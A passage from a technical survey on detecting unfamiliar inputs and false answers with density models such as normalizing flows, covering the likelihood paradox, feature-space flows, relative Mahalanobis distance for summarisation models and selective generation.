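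Badaracco and colleagues propose testing instead whether the data are compatible with the model within the uncertainty of the fit. Letting the model's parameters vary within that uncertainty allowed them to trust the same model on test sets up to ten times larger. They use mixtures of Gaussians, for which the uncertainty is easy to compute. Each component has its own covariance matrix, which is impractically large in 4096 dimensions, so the hidden states would need heavy compression first. *An end-to-end pipeline for uncertainty-aware validation of generative AI*, a similar proposal from 2025, estimated the uncertainty from an ensemble of normalizing flows. When Badaracco and colleagues tried a related approach, adjusting only the weights of the flows in an ensemble, the estimated uncertainty was too small and the test still failed on large datasets.

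## Why flows can rate unfamiliar data as likely

A perfect density model can rate unfamiliar data as likely in theoretical examples, and flows trained on photographs do so in practice. Researchers call this the likelihood paradox. Some of its causes could also affect flows fitted to hidden states.

### The finding

Nalisnick et al. (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that flows trained on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) gave higher likelihoods to house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) than to CIFAR-10 images. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, reported the same result at about the same time. They inferred that the flow maps house numbers closer to the origin than its training images, but a larger log-determinant could also produce the higher likelihood.

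In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested RealNVP and Glow on more pairs of datasets. The table compares their AUROCs with those that Bomatter and colleagues obtained from a continuous flow trained by flow matching. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

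| Training set | OOD set | RealNVP | Glow | Continuous flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.105 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.529 | 0.496 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.179 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.691 | 0.728 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.980 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.108 | 0.133 | – |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |

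An AUROC of 0.06 means that the house number had the higher likelihood in 94 percent of pairs. Reversing the score would fix that case but cause errors in others, because flows trained on house numbers correctly give photographs lower likelihoods. The worst failures occur when the training images are varied and the unfamiliar ones are simple.

Newer models have not solved the problem. The continuous flow did only slightly better than its predecessors on house numbers. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels.

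Good results on such benchmarks can also be misleading. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the CelebA portraits to the size of CIFAR-10 images instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images, which would have made them blurry and easy to recognise. They cite an earlier detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 after the same change.

### Flows learn to predict pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the paradox to what coupling layers learn most easily. In their version of the layer, a network predicts some of the pixels from the others. The layer subtracts the prediction and multiplies the remaining error r by exp(s). Apart from a constant, a pixel value then contributes

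s − ½ r² exp(2s)

to the log-likelihood, if no later layer changes it. The best scale is exp(s) = 1/|r|, which gives −log |r| − ½. Halving the prediction error therefore adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, per value. Over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is 2,129 nats. An image can thus earn a high likelihood by having predictable pixels, whatever it depicts.

Pixels are usually predictable from their neighbours, and standard flows make the prediction easy by splitting the image in a checkerboard pattern. In a flow trained on images of clothing, the networks predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits about as well as those of clothes. Their scale outputs were largest in backgrounds and other patches of uniform colour.

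Removing the neighbours did not solve the problem. The team built a flow whose layers alternately predict the bottom half of the image from the top and the top from the bottom. The first layer predicted poorly, as expected. The second and third were almost perfect, even on digits, though the flow was trained on clothing and could not have worked out a digit from half an image. This happened because the first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer used it to predict the top. The team calls this co-adaptation.

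To test their account, they made both shortcuts harder to use. One design divides the image into quadrants and predicts each from the previous one, so information must pass through several layers before returning to where it started. Another gives the prediction networks a bottleneck of as few as 10 numbers. Both changes made clothing more likely than digits on average, as it should be. For flows trained on CelebA, the changes narrowed the gap, but house numbers were still slightly more likely than faces. The shortcuts are therefore part of the cause, but possibly not all of it.

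A further experiment rules out lack of capacity as the cause. Flows separated two datasets cleanly when trained to raise the likelihood of one and lower that of the other. But a flow trained to reject CelebA still rated house numbers about as likely as CIFAR-10, and one trained to reject house numbers still rated CelebA about as likely as CIFAR-10. Detectors trained on labelled hallucinations could likewise miss kinds of hallucination that were not in their training data.

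### Simple data have low entropy

Another explanation concerns the data. Let P be the distribution of normal data, Q that of the unfamiliar data, and p_φ the fitted model. Applying the earlier identity for the expected loss to both distributions and subtracting gives

E_P[log p_φ] − E_Q[log p_φ] = H(Q) − H(P) + KL(Q ‖ p_φ) − KL(P ‖ p_φ)

The left side should be positive for likelihood to work as a detector. It can be negative when Q has much lower entropy than P, even if the model fits P perfectly and the last term is zero. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on this decomposition, which they credit to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem.

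Suppose that familiar data follow a standard Gaussian P, the flow models P exactly, and unfamiliar data follow a Gaussian Q with the same mean but half the standard deviation in every coordinate. Per coordinate, the entropy of Q is 0.693 nats lower than that of P, and KL(Q‖P) is 0.318 nats, so the log-likelihood of unfamiliar data is 0.375 nats higher on average. In 3,072 dimensions, the difference is 1,152 nats. When low likelihood is used to detect unfamiliar data, the AUROC is 0.30 in one dimension, 0.20 in two and 0.02 in ten.

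*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al.) gives a related explanation, based on the location and variance of the two datasets and the model's curvature. It shows that the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result would persist in any Glow model with a constant log-determinant, whatever its parameters, if the base density is log-concave, as a Gaussian is.

Experiments with altered images support the entropy account. Bomatter and colleagues scored corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 images with their continuous flow. Corruptions that remove detail made the images score as more normal than the originals, with an AUROC of 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for changes in contrast. All four kinds of added noise gave an AUROC of 1.00. The images rated most likely in the whole test were simple ones with constant backgrounds, including some from CIFAR-10.

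Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to the house-number images and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily with the amount of noise and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. This result fits both explanations, because noise raises entropy and also makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours. The explanations are largely compatible, since one describes which data receive high likelihoods and the other describes how a flow comes to assign them.

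### Tiny estimation errors are enough

Some researchers instead attribute the paradox to estimation error. The Gaussian example above does not depend on such error, because its two distributions overlap. But photographs of animals and photographs of house numbers hardly overlap. If P gives house numbers no probability, KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite, and a perfect model would reject them all. On this view, the paradox exists only because real flows place some probability where there are no training data.

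The entropy formula shows how little misplaced probability it takes. Suppose that P and Q do not overlap, and the model gives a share w of its probability to Q and the rest to P, with the right shape within each. The difference in average log-likelihood is then

log((1 − w)/w) + H(Q) − H(P)

If Q has an entropy 1,000 nats lower than P, the flow rates unfamiliar data as more likely whenever w exceeds about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. An error of that size has no measurable effect on the training loss. Estimation error and entropy are therefore parts of one explanation, since the lower Q's entropy is, the smaller the error needed to make the flow rate unfamiliar data as more likely.

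More training data of the same kind would not reliably remove such an error. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that, for any bounded density and any finite training set, another density has the same values at every training point and arbitrarily high values at a chosen list of other points. Both densities give the training data the same likelihood, so the design of the flow determines which one training produces.

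### Corrections to the score

Kim and Yoon's proposed remedy, SPEM, adds more noise to inputs that look less familiar. It first passes every training image through a pretrained image network, clips extreme values and stores the resulting feature vectors. For a new image, it finds the highest cosine similarity λ between the image's features and the stored ones. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to the pixels, where α is a chosen constant, and computes the flow's log-likelihood. The flow needs no retraining. Across ten pairs of datasets, SPEM consistently restored the expected order.

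A second experiment raises doubt about how much the flow contributes. The method worked about as well when the researchers gave the flow only the noise, without the image. The flow could then learn about the image only from the amount of noise, which depends only on λ. The length of a noise vector in 3,072 dimensions gives its standard deviation to within about 1.3 percent, so the flow mostly measures a quantity that the method has already computed. SPEM is good evidence that entropy drives the likelihood, but applying it to hidden states would require a reliable measure of similarity to normal answers, and one could use that measure directly.

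Other corrections keep the input unchanged. Bomatter and colleagues compared several on a continuous flow trained on CIFAR-10, using house numbers as the unfamiliar data. Typicality raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.790, DoSE to 0.802 and WAIC to 0.332. Subtracting the image's compressed size from the negative log-likelihood, so that simple images lose their advantage, gave 0.782. For a flow trained on CelebA, however, this subtraction gave 0.077, worse than no correction. Their goodness-of-fit test on z was the most consistent, with AUROCs of 0.946 and 0.986 for the two flows. But its AUROC was only 0.671 for telling portraits from CIFAR-10 images, and it tended to flag ordinary images with large flat backgrounds.

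### Modelling features instead of pixels

Hidden states are more like the internal features of an image network than like pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained RealNVP on 1,792-dimensional feature vectors from EfficientNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.060 to 0.733, and all five other pairings of CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN reached at least 0.999. Since the features still had more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, the lower dimension alone probably does not explain the gain.

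Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, asked whether a flow on such features improves on the Mahalanobis distance. They started with a whitening flow, which is equivalent to a Gaussian, and added ten coupling layers whose scale and shift outputs were initially zero, so training began at the Gaussian's performance. They fitted a separate flow for each class at several layers of an image classifier, stopped training when the validation likelihood no longer rose, and combined the layers' scores with learned weights.

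The gradual start helped the residual flow detect unfamiliar data. On the first layer of a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with a reduced version of ImageNet as the unfamiliar data, it reached an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.970 for both an ordinary flow and the Mahalanobis distance. The residual flow improved steadily during training, whereas the ordinary flow started low and rose erratically.

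The full method also shifts each input slightly in the direction that raises its likelihood before scoring it. The researchers chose the size of this shift and the layer weights once using 1,000 real OOD images and once using normal images that they had altered to fool the classifier. The table gives the AUROCs for the CIFAR-100 classifiers, where the gains were largest. LSUN is a set of scene photographs.

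| Classifier | OOD set | Mahalanobis, real OOD images | Flow, real OOD images | Mahalanobis, altered images | Flow, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | SVHN | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| ResNet | TinyImageNet | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.769 | 0.901 |
| ResNet | LSUN | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.662 | 0.872 |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 0.961 | 0.975 | 0.856 | 0.879 |
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet | 0.966 | 0.985 | 0.927 | 0.981 |
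| DenseNet | LSUN | 0.949 | 0.989 | 0.950 | 0.989 |

For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, both methods scored between 0.966 and 1.000, so there was little room to improve. Over all 36 comparisons, the flow scored higher in 33, tied in two and scored 0.003 lower in one. This is the clearest evidence that a flow can beat a Gaussian on the same features, but it relies on class labels, which have no obvious equivalent in a language model's answers.

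### Normalised features and short training

In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) trained a ten-block Glow without labels on the vectors that enter a frozen classifier's last layer. They scaled every vector to length one and trained for a single pass over the data. The next table gives AUROCs for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k. Textures contains close-ups of surfaces, iNaturalist contains plants and animals, and SUN and Places contain scenes. ReAct is a rival method that uses the classifier's outputs.

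| Classifier | Method | Textures | iNaturalist | SUN | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Flow, normalised | 0.982 | 0.818 | 0.786 | 0.725 |
| ResNet50 | Flow, unnormalised | 0.870 | 0.498 | 0.602 | 0.589 |
| ResNet50 | ReAct | 0.904 | 0.964 | 0.944 | 0.919 |
| Swin-T | Flow, normalised | 0.929 | 0.922 | 0.820 | 0.770 |
| Swin-T | Flow, unnormalised | 0.879 | 0.893 | 0.823 | 0.796 |
| Swin-T | ReAct | 0.855 | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.793 |

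The headline result of 0.982 is for Textures, the dataset least like ImageNet. On the other three datasets, the same flow did much worse than ReAct. With features from Swin-T, a transformer, the two methods performed similarly.

Cook and colleagues explain that normalising vectors to the same length helps because longer vectors produce more confident classifications. A very clear picture of a cat may therefore have an unusually long vector and a low likelihood, even though nothing about it is unfamiliar. Normalising helped greatly with ResNet50, but with Swin-T it helped on two datasets and slightly hurt on the other two. For hidden states, flows are worth testing both with and without normalisation.

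A more surprising remedy is to stop training early. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.961 at the start of the training record and 0.844 after about a thousand passes. Ordinary overfitting explains only part of the fall, because the AUROC peaked long before the validation loss began to rise. As the flow learned the normal features, the likelihood of the unfamiliar ones rose too. Cook and colleagues also found that flows with a better fit were not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar data. A residual flow, a different design from Zisselman and Tamar's despite the name, estimates densities very well but scored 0.803 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, while the simpler RealNVP scored 0.863.

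Other studies contradict this as general advice. Zisselman and Tamar's flows got better at detecting unfamiliar data as they trained. Ding and colleagues varied the size, learning rate and training time of diffusion models on image features, and the models that fit better detected more unfamiliar data. In one experiment in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025), the log-likelihood did not separate familiar from unfamiliar data after 59 passes over the training data, but separated them clearly after 1,999.

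The studies differ in their features, density models and starting points, and no single experiment explains why their results conflict. In Cook and colleagues' experiments, the best time to stop training depended on the OOD dataset. Someone with only normal examples therefore cannot find it, and can at best fix a training time in advance, as Cook and colleagues did.

### Diffusion models on features

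Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on feature vectors of ImageNet images and computed log-likelihoods with the trace integral and Hutchinson's estimate. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card. With features from a vision transformer, the average AUROC over four out-of-distribution datasets was 0.952, compared with 0.929 for the best alternative that didn't use class labels. With labels, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.960, and a version of the diffusion model that used the predicted class reached 0.964.

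Scores depended more on the features than on the detector. With three image networks trained without labels, the diffusion model averaged 0.638, 0.872 and 0.932, while the competing methods were within about 0.03 of each other on each network. The diffusion model fell behind on convolutional networks. With ResNet-50d it scored 0.832, while a method that measures the distance to nearby training vectors scored 0.897. Ding and colleagues suspect this is because those features have more dimensions, at least 2,048 compared with 768 for the vision transformer. Many language models also have hidden states with at least 2,048 dimensions.

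Järve and colleagues ran a similar experiment on features from ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier. They separated near OOD data, which resemble the normal data, from far OOD data, which look very different. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, other everyday photographs count as near, while digits and textures count as far.

| Normal data | OOD data | Diffusion log-likelihood | Gaussian | Best rival |
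|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.772 | 0.939 |

The Gaussian here ignores correlations between coordinates, so it is weaker than the Mahalanobis distance. It still beat the diffusion model by a wide margin on ImageNet-200, the most varied dataset. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or badly tuned for this dataset. A more flexible density model can therefore do worse than a crude one, with no sign of the problem during training.

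Studies differ in which datasets they label near or far. Ding and colleagues count iNaturalist as far from ImageNet, whereas Cook and colleagues count only Textures as far. A high average can therefore come mostly from easy cases. Within each study, the near data were usually harder. For example, Ding and colleagues' diffusion model scored 0.991 on iNaturalist and 0.914 on ImageNet-O, their only near dataset.

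### Why the paradox is rare in tables

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested flows on 47 tabular datasets, such as medical measurements. For each dataset, they trained a NICE flow on half the normal rows and scored the other half together with the anomalies. The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of 14 methods, and the next best averaged 0.836. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on only one dataset, at 0.465, and most of the other methods were also below 0.5 there.

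They argue that a low AUROC is paradoxical only if other detectors do well on the same data. They define the paradox as occurring when more than a share β of the rival methods beat the flow, and each of these beats it by more than γ. This definition is lenient, because a single rival that beats the flow by γ or less is enough for the result not to count as a paradox. The conclusion doesn't depend on the definition, however, because no rival beat the flow by more than 0.166 in any table.

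One of their explanations is low dimension, since most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns. If the unfamiliar data have lower entropy in each coordinate, the error in the average log-likelihood can grow in proportion to the number of coordinates, as in the Gaussian example. To test this, they compressed images to varying numbers of independent components. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. For CelebA against SVHN, it rose from 0.121 to 0.471. Lower dimension weakened the paradox but did not remove it. But when the flow was trained on SVHN instead, compression reduced the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.993 to 0.862.

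Their other explanation is that columns in a table are less correlated than pixels. They measured this by the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many numbers it takes to locate a data point. For images, it was at most 2 percent of the full dimension. CIFAR-10 images, for example, have 3,072 values but an intrinsic dimension of about 11. For four example tables, it was between 39 and 81 percent of the full dimension.

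Their results on image features fit this explanation less well. The estimated intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 features was 23 out of 512, or 4.5 percent. That is ten times the ratio for pixels but far below the ratio for tabular data, yet the flow reached an AUROC of 0.953 on these features. Good detection evidently does not require weak correlation, and what the features represent may matter more.

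### What carries over to hidden states

Hidden states are closer to images than to tables in their dimension and in how strongly their coordinates are correlated. Like tables, however, they have no spatial layout, so a flow cannot use the shortcut of predicting values from their neighbours. This only partly protects against rating unfamiliar data as likely, because co-adaptation does not depend on neighbouring values and the entropy argument applies to any vectors.

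The closest match to these hidden states is the features of other trained networks, especially those that process text. Kim and colleagues included five datasets of text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages. Their flow had an AUROC of 0.759 on news articles from AG News, 0.655 on newsgroup posts, 0.619 on Amazon reviews and 0.501 on film reviews from IMDb. It beat the other deep detectors on all of these except IMDb, where none exceeded 0.54. The paradox did not appear, but detection was mostly poor. The results on image features, where AUROCs were above 0.95, are probably too optimistic a guide to hidden states.

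The image results support some expectations about language models. Text that varies little, such as boilerplate or a phrase repeated many times, may well receive undeservedly high likelihoods, and one can test this without labelled errors. A false answer often differs from a true one only in a name or a date, so the near OOD results are the more relevant comparison. Changing the layer or the way tokens are combined may also matter more than changing the density model.

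Results on images are not enough to predict a flow's AUROC for detecting false answers. Image classifiers learn to group pictures by class, and across 80 of them Cook and colleagues found that flows detected textures better when the classes formed tight clusters, with a correlation of 0.72. Next-token prediction does not train a language model to cluster true answers. The image results also don't show whether the hidden states of false answers have higher or lower entropy than those of true ones, which affects whether a flow will underrate or overrate them. A few hundred labelled answers would be enough for a first check, which could compress the hidden states to a few dozen dimensions and compare the spread of the two groups. If the false answers have a similar centre and a smaller spread, their likelihoods will tend to be too high, and a better-fitting flow will not correct that.

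## Flagging atypical inputs and generations

Some detectors are meant only to flag text that differs from the reference set, whether or not it is false. A summarisation tool, for example, might use one to decline documents unlike its training data. A flow suits this task in principle, but no published study appears to have fitted one to the hidden states of a large language model and used its log-likelihood to flag unusual inputs or outputs. Luo and colleagues modelled such states on a large scale but did not test their model as a detector. Nielsen and colleagues used an exact density as an anomaly score, but their model is a probabilistic circuit, not a flow. A circuit multiplies simple densities for separate groups of coordinates and takes weighted averages of the products, so the time to compute a density grows linearly with the circuit's size.

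The closest tests of flows use either a small transformer that processes network traffic or the embeddings of vision-language models. Most of the evidence on language models themselves comes from Gaussian density models.

### Flows on the features of a small transformer

*SAFE-NID* (Matejek, Gehani and colleagues, 2025) uses flows to detect new kinds of cyberattack. Its classifier is a two-block transformer that reads the first 1,500 bytes of a network packet as tokens and averages their vectors. Three ordinary layers of 256, 128 and 64 units then combine this average with information from the packet's header and classify the packet as benign or malicious. The flows model the output of one of these three layers. This output has fewer dimensions than a language model's hidden states, and its features already separate the two classes.

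The team trained one flow on benign packets and another on known attacks, each with 20 RealNVP blocks. They added a little Gaussian noise to the features during training and scoring. The classifier assigns each new packet a label, and the out-of-distribution score is the packet's negative log-likelihood under the flow for that label.

To simulate new attacks, the researchers left one type of attack out of the training data at a time. For three of these types, a convolutional classifier caught more than 99 percent of the packets when the type was in its training data and less than 8 percent when it was left out. The paper reports that the transformer and flow detected such unfamiliar packets with an AUROC of over 0.97.

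A Gaussian also did very well on the same transformer. For FTP-Patator, an attack that guesses passwords, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.995, the highest that either the Gaussian or the flow reached on any withheld attack. The classifier's own confidence scored only 0.403. The choice of features mattered too, since the best Gaussian on the convolutional classifier scored 0.830 on this attack.

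Even these AUROCs could mean many false alarms in practice. The tests had 600 to 2,000 known packets for every novel one. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a detector that caught every novel packet would still raise 30 to 100 false alarms for each one it caught.

In *DAAIN* (2021), a flow on 1,784 activations of a computer-vision network did not give lower likelihoods to OOD or adversarially altered inputs, so the team fed the flow's output z to a classifier instead of using the density. The flow had about seven times as many dimensions as the largest in *SAFE-NID*, which may have contributed to the failure.

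### From low density to model ignorance

Ju and colleagues offer an argument for why low density should indicate that a model is out of its depth. Their method, REPVLM, is the flow on the sphere described earlier, which models the embeddings of images and captions from vision-language models such as CLIP. An embedding here is the final vector for a whole image or caption, scaled to length one. They define the model's ignorance about an input, or epistemic uncertainty, as the variance of its embedding across all the encoders that the training data leave plausible. Measuring this directly would require many versions of the encoder, so they connect it to density in three steps:

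1. *Ignorance and sensitivity.* If the embedding changes roughly linearly with small changes in the encoder's parameters, its total variance is about tr(J Σ Jᵀ). Here J contains the derivatives of the embedding with respect to the parameters, and Σ is the covariance of the plausible parameter values. Uncertainty is therefore high where the embedding is sensitive to the parameters.
2. *Sensitivity and input density.* Training ends where the gradient of the average loss is zero. Ju and colleagues expect the encoder to be insensitive where training inputs are common, whereas nothing constrains its sensitivity where they are absent.
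3. *Input density and embedding density.* Common inputs have embeddings in dense regions and rare inputs have embeddings in sparse ones. The density of an embedding can then stand in for the density of the input, which nobody can compute.

The claim that embedding density follows input density is the weakest part of the argument, and Ju and colleagues present it as an assumption. An encoder discards information and can map a rare kind of input to a tight cluster, where the density is high. They are optimistic because CLIP's training pulls matching images and captions together and spreads embeddings over the sphere. Ordinary next-token prediction has no such objective, so this reasoning does not apply to a language model's hidden states.

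The claim about sensitivity is also open to doubt. As Ju and colleagues acknowledge, the gradient can be zero on average even if the sensitivity is high at some common inputs. Suppose an encoder has one parameter θ and computes θx. The derivative with respect to θ is x, so the uncertainty is x² times the variance of θ. If every training input lies near x = 10, the uncertainty is high there and zero at x = 0, where there are no data.

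### How the flow compares with simpler scores

Ju and colleagues tested whether the density identifies images that CLIP misclassifies. CLIP classifies an image by picking the phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", whose embedding is closest to the image's. The researchers discarded the 90 percent of images with the highest uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest. The table gives results for a CLIP model with 512-dimensional embeddings, using reference data from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images. The single Gaussian is equivalent to the Mahalanobis distance. The last two columns use the embedding's cosine similarity to the mean and the embedding's length before scaling.

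| Test images | Flow | Single Gaussian | Gaussian mixture | Similarity to mean | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0.733 | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.704 | 0.672 |
| Food101 | 0.904 | 0.907 | 0.826 | 0.917 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.829 | 0.812 | 0.804 | 0.806 |
| ObjectNet | 0.746 | 0.714 | 0.585 | 0.693 | 0.676 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.885 | 0.792 | 0.780 | 0.788 | 0.755 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.656 | 0.661 | 0.469 | 0.672 | 0.664 |

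The flow was best on four of the six test sets. Across three choices of reference data, it beat the single Gaussian in 11 of 18 comparisons. With a larger CLIP model, it beat the Gaussian in all 18, often by a wide margin, but the length of the embedding was then competitive with the flow. On ObjectNet, for example, the flow fitted to Conceptual Captions scored 0.879 and the length scored 0.878.

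A more flexible model was not always better, since the Gaussian mixture did worse than the single Gaussian on every row of the table. Much of the flow's advantage also came from modelling the data on a sphere. On ImageNet-1K, the single Gaussian scored 0.674, a flow with a Gaussian base in flat space scored 0.697, and a flow on the sphere scored 0.733. This difference is a reason to compare flat and spherical flows when modelling normalised hidden states.

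The paper's main claim, a near-perfect correlation between uncertainty and error, is weaker than it sounds. The paper measures this with a rank correlation between the share of images discarded and the accuracy on the rest, which equals 1 whenever accuracy rises at every step, however small the rise. On ImageNet-Sketch, the flow had a perfect correlation but lower accuracy than three of the four other methods in the table.

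The flow did better with Conceptual Captions as reference data than with LAION on five of the six test sets. This is surprising because the CLIP model in the table was trained on LAION-2B, so a sample of that dataset should best represent its training data. Ju and colleagues attribute such differences to the cleanliness of the data. Liu and colleagues worry that the right reference statistics are unavailable when training data are proprietary, but a smaller, cleaner collection may sometimes work better.

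The method was much less reliable with SigLIP, another vision-language model. On ImageNet-1K, with Conceptual Captions as the reference, accuracy tended to fall as the researchers discarded more of the images the method rated uncertain (rank correlation −0.693). Ranking images by embedding length instead gave a correlation of 1. Ju and colleagues suggest that SigLIP's embeddings contain more information about texture, so density reflects texture as well as meaning. They add that errors on familiar kinds of images come from confusing similar classes, not from a lack of training data. The flow still worked well on images from unfamiliar sources, such as sketches.

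A similar problem could affect language models, whose hidden states must contain whatever helps predict the next token, including style and formatting. An unusual layout could then lower the density that a flow assigns to an otherwise ordinary request.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared two Gaussians to account for features that vary in all text. They studied summarisation and translation with encoder-decoder transformers, which use one network to encode the input and another to generate the output. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over the input tokens to get one vector, and over the output tokens to get another.

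Let MD(z; μ, Σ) be the squared Mahalanobis distance of z from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, fitted to the training domain. The relative distance subtracts the distance from a background Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, fitted to a broad collection of text:

RMD(z) = MD(z; μ, Σ) − MD(z; μ₀, Σ₀)

A positive score suggests that the text fits the background better than the training domain. Up to a constant, RMD is twice the likelihood-ratio score described earlier when both densities are Gaussian. Variation common to the domain and the background cancels, so it no longer hides a small shift between them.

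When the two covariances are equal, all the quadratic terms cancel and the score becomes

RMD(z) = 2(μ₀ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z + constant

This is a linear classifier that separates the training domain from the background. Ren and colleagues also trained such a classifier directly, using logistic regression on examples from both collections. It needs no labelled failures because the background text is the second class.

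They fine-tuned the summarisation model PEGASUS on BBC news and fitted each Gaussian to 10,000 examples. For the inputs, they fitted the background Gaussian to C4, a large collection of web pages. For the outputs, they fitted the reference Gaussian to human-written summaries and the background Gaussian to the model's own summaries of web pages. The table gives AUROCs for detecting articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from a mixture of news publishers (Newsroom), stories from Reddit, and chat dialogues (SAMSum). Perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own output tokens.

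| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Input classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Output perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Output classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

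Subtracting the background helped most with inputs from other news publishers, which resemble the training data. The plain distance was already nearly perfect at flagging Reddit stories and dialogues. CNN and Daily Mail articles looked slightly more familiar by perplexity than the BBC articles the model had trained on.

The classifier had the highest AUROC in most columns, but RMD better separated slightly unfamiliar text from very unfamiliar text. This helps when a system should still process news from a new publisher but refuse a chat log.

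The relative distance can also make detection worse. For translations of legal text, the input AUROC was 0.511 with MD and 0.389 with RMD. Legal text shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than the other test sets did, so it may not have been very unfamiliar to the model, even though it was labeled OOD.

These models are small and old by current standards. Ren and colleagues expected the method to work on decoder-only models, the design of most current language models, but did not test it on them.

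### Deciding when to abstain

Refusing every unfamiliar input would lose many good outputs, so Ren and colleagues also tried to predict output quality. In what they call selective generation, the system produces an output only when its predicted quality is high. They wanted to avoid failures like that of a summariser trained on BBC articles, which responded to some CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

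Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, to measure how well each score's ranking of the summaries matched the workers' ratings.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

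Perplexity was useful on familiar text but much less so on dialogues, where its correlation was only 0.068. RMD, by contrast, was better than perplexity when the datasets were mixed but almost useless for telling good summaries of BBC articles from bad ones. Much of its success probably came from recognising which dataset an article belonged to. A density score that reliably detects strange questions may therefore still miss errors on ordinary ones.

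The two scores complement each other, so Ren and colleagues converted each to a percentile rank and added them:

PR_sum = PR(perplexity) + PR(RMD)

The system abstains when the combined score is too high. This method needs no quality labels, and it did nearly as well as a linear regression trained on automatic quality scores, which reached 0.422 on the mixed data. The combined score left the highest-quality summaries and translations at almost every abstention rate. For translation, the distance score alone beat perplexity only when the system abstained on more than about 65 percent of inputs.

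Replacing both Gaussians with flows could capture differences that a pair of Gaussians misses, while perplexity would still cover uncertainty on familiar inputs.

### Agents that operate screens

An unfamiliar input can do more damage when a model acts on it. *GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that read a screenshot and an instruction, then click, type or scroll. An agent that misunderstands an unsupported request might reset a phone.

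GEM reduces each input to one number. It takes an embedding of the screenshot and instruction from inside the agent and computes its distance d from the mean embedding of the training data. It then fits a mixture of m one-dimensional Gaussians to the training distances:

p(d) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(d; μⱼ, σⱼ²)

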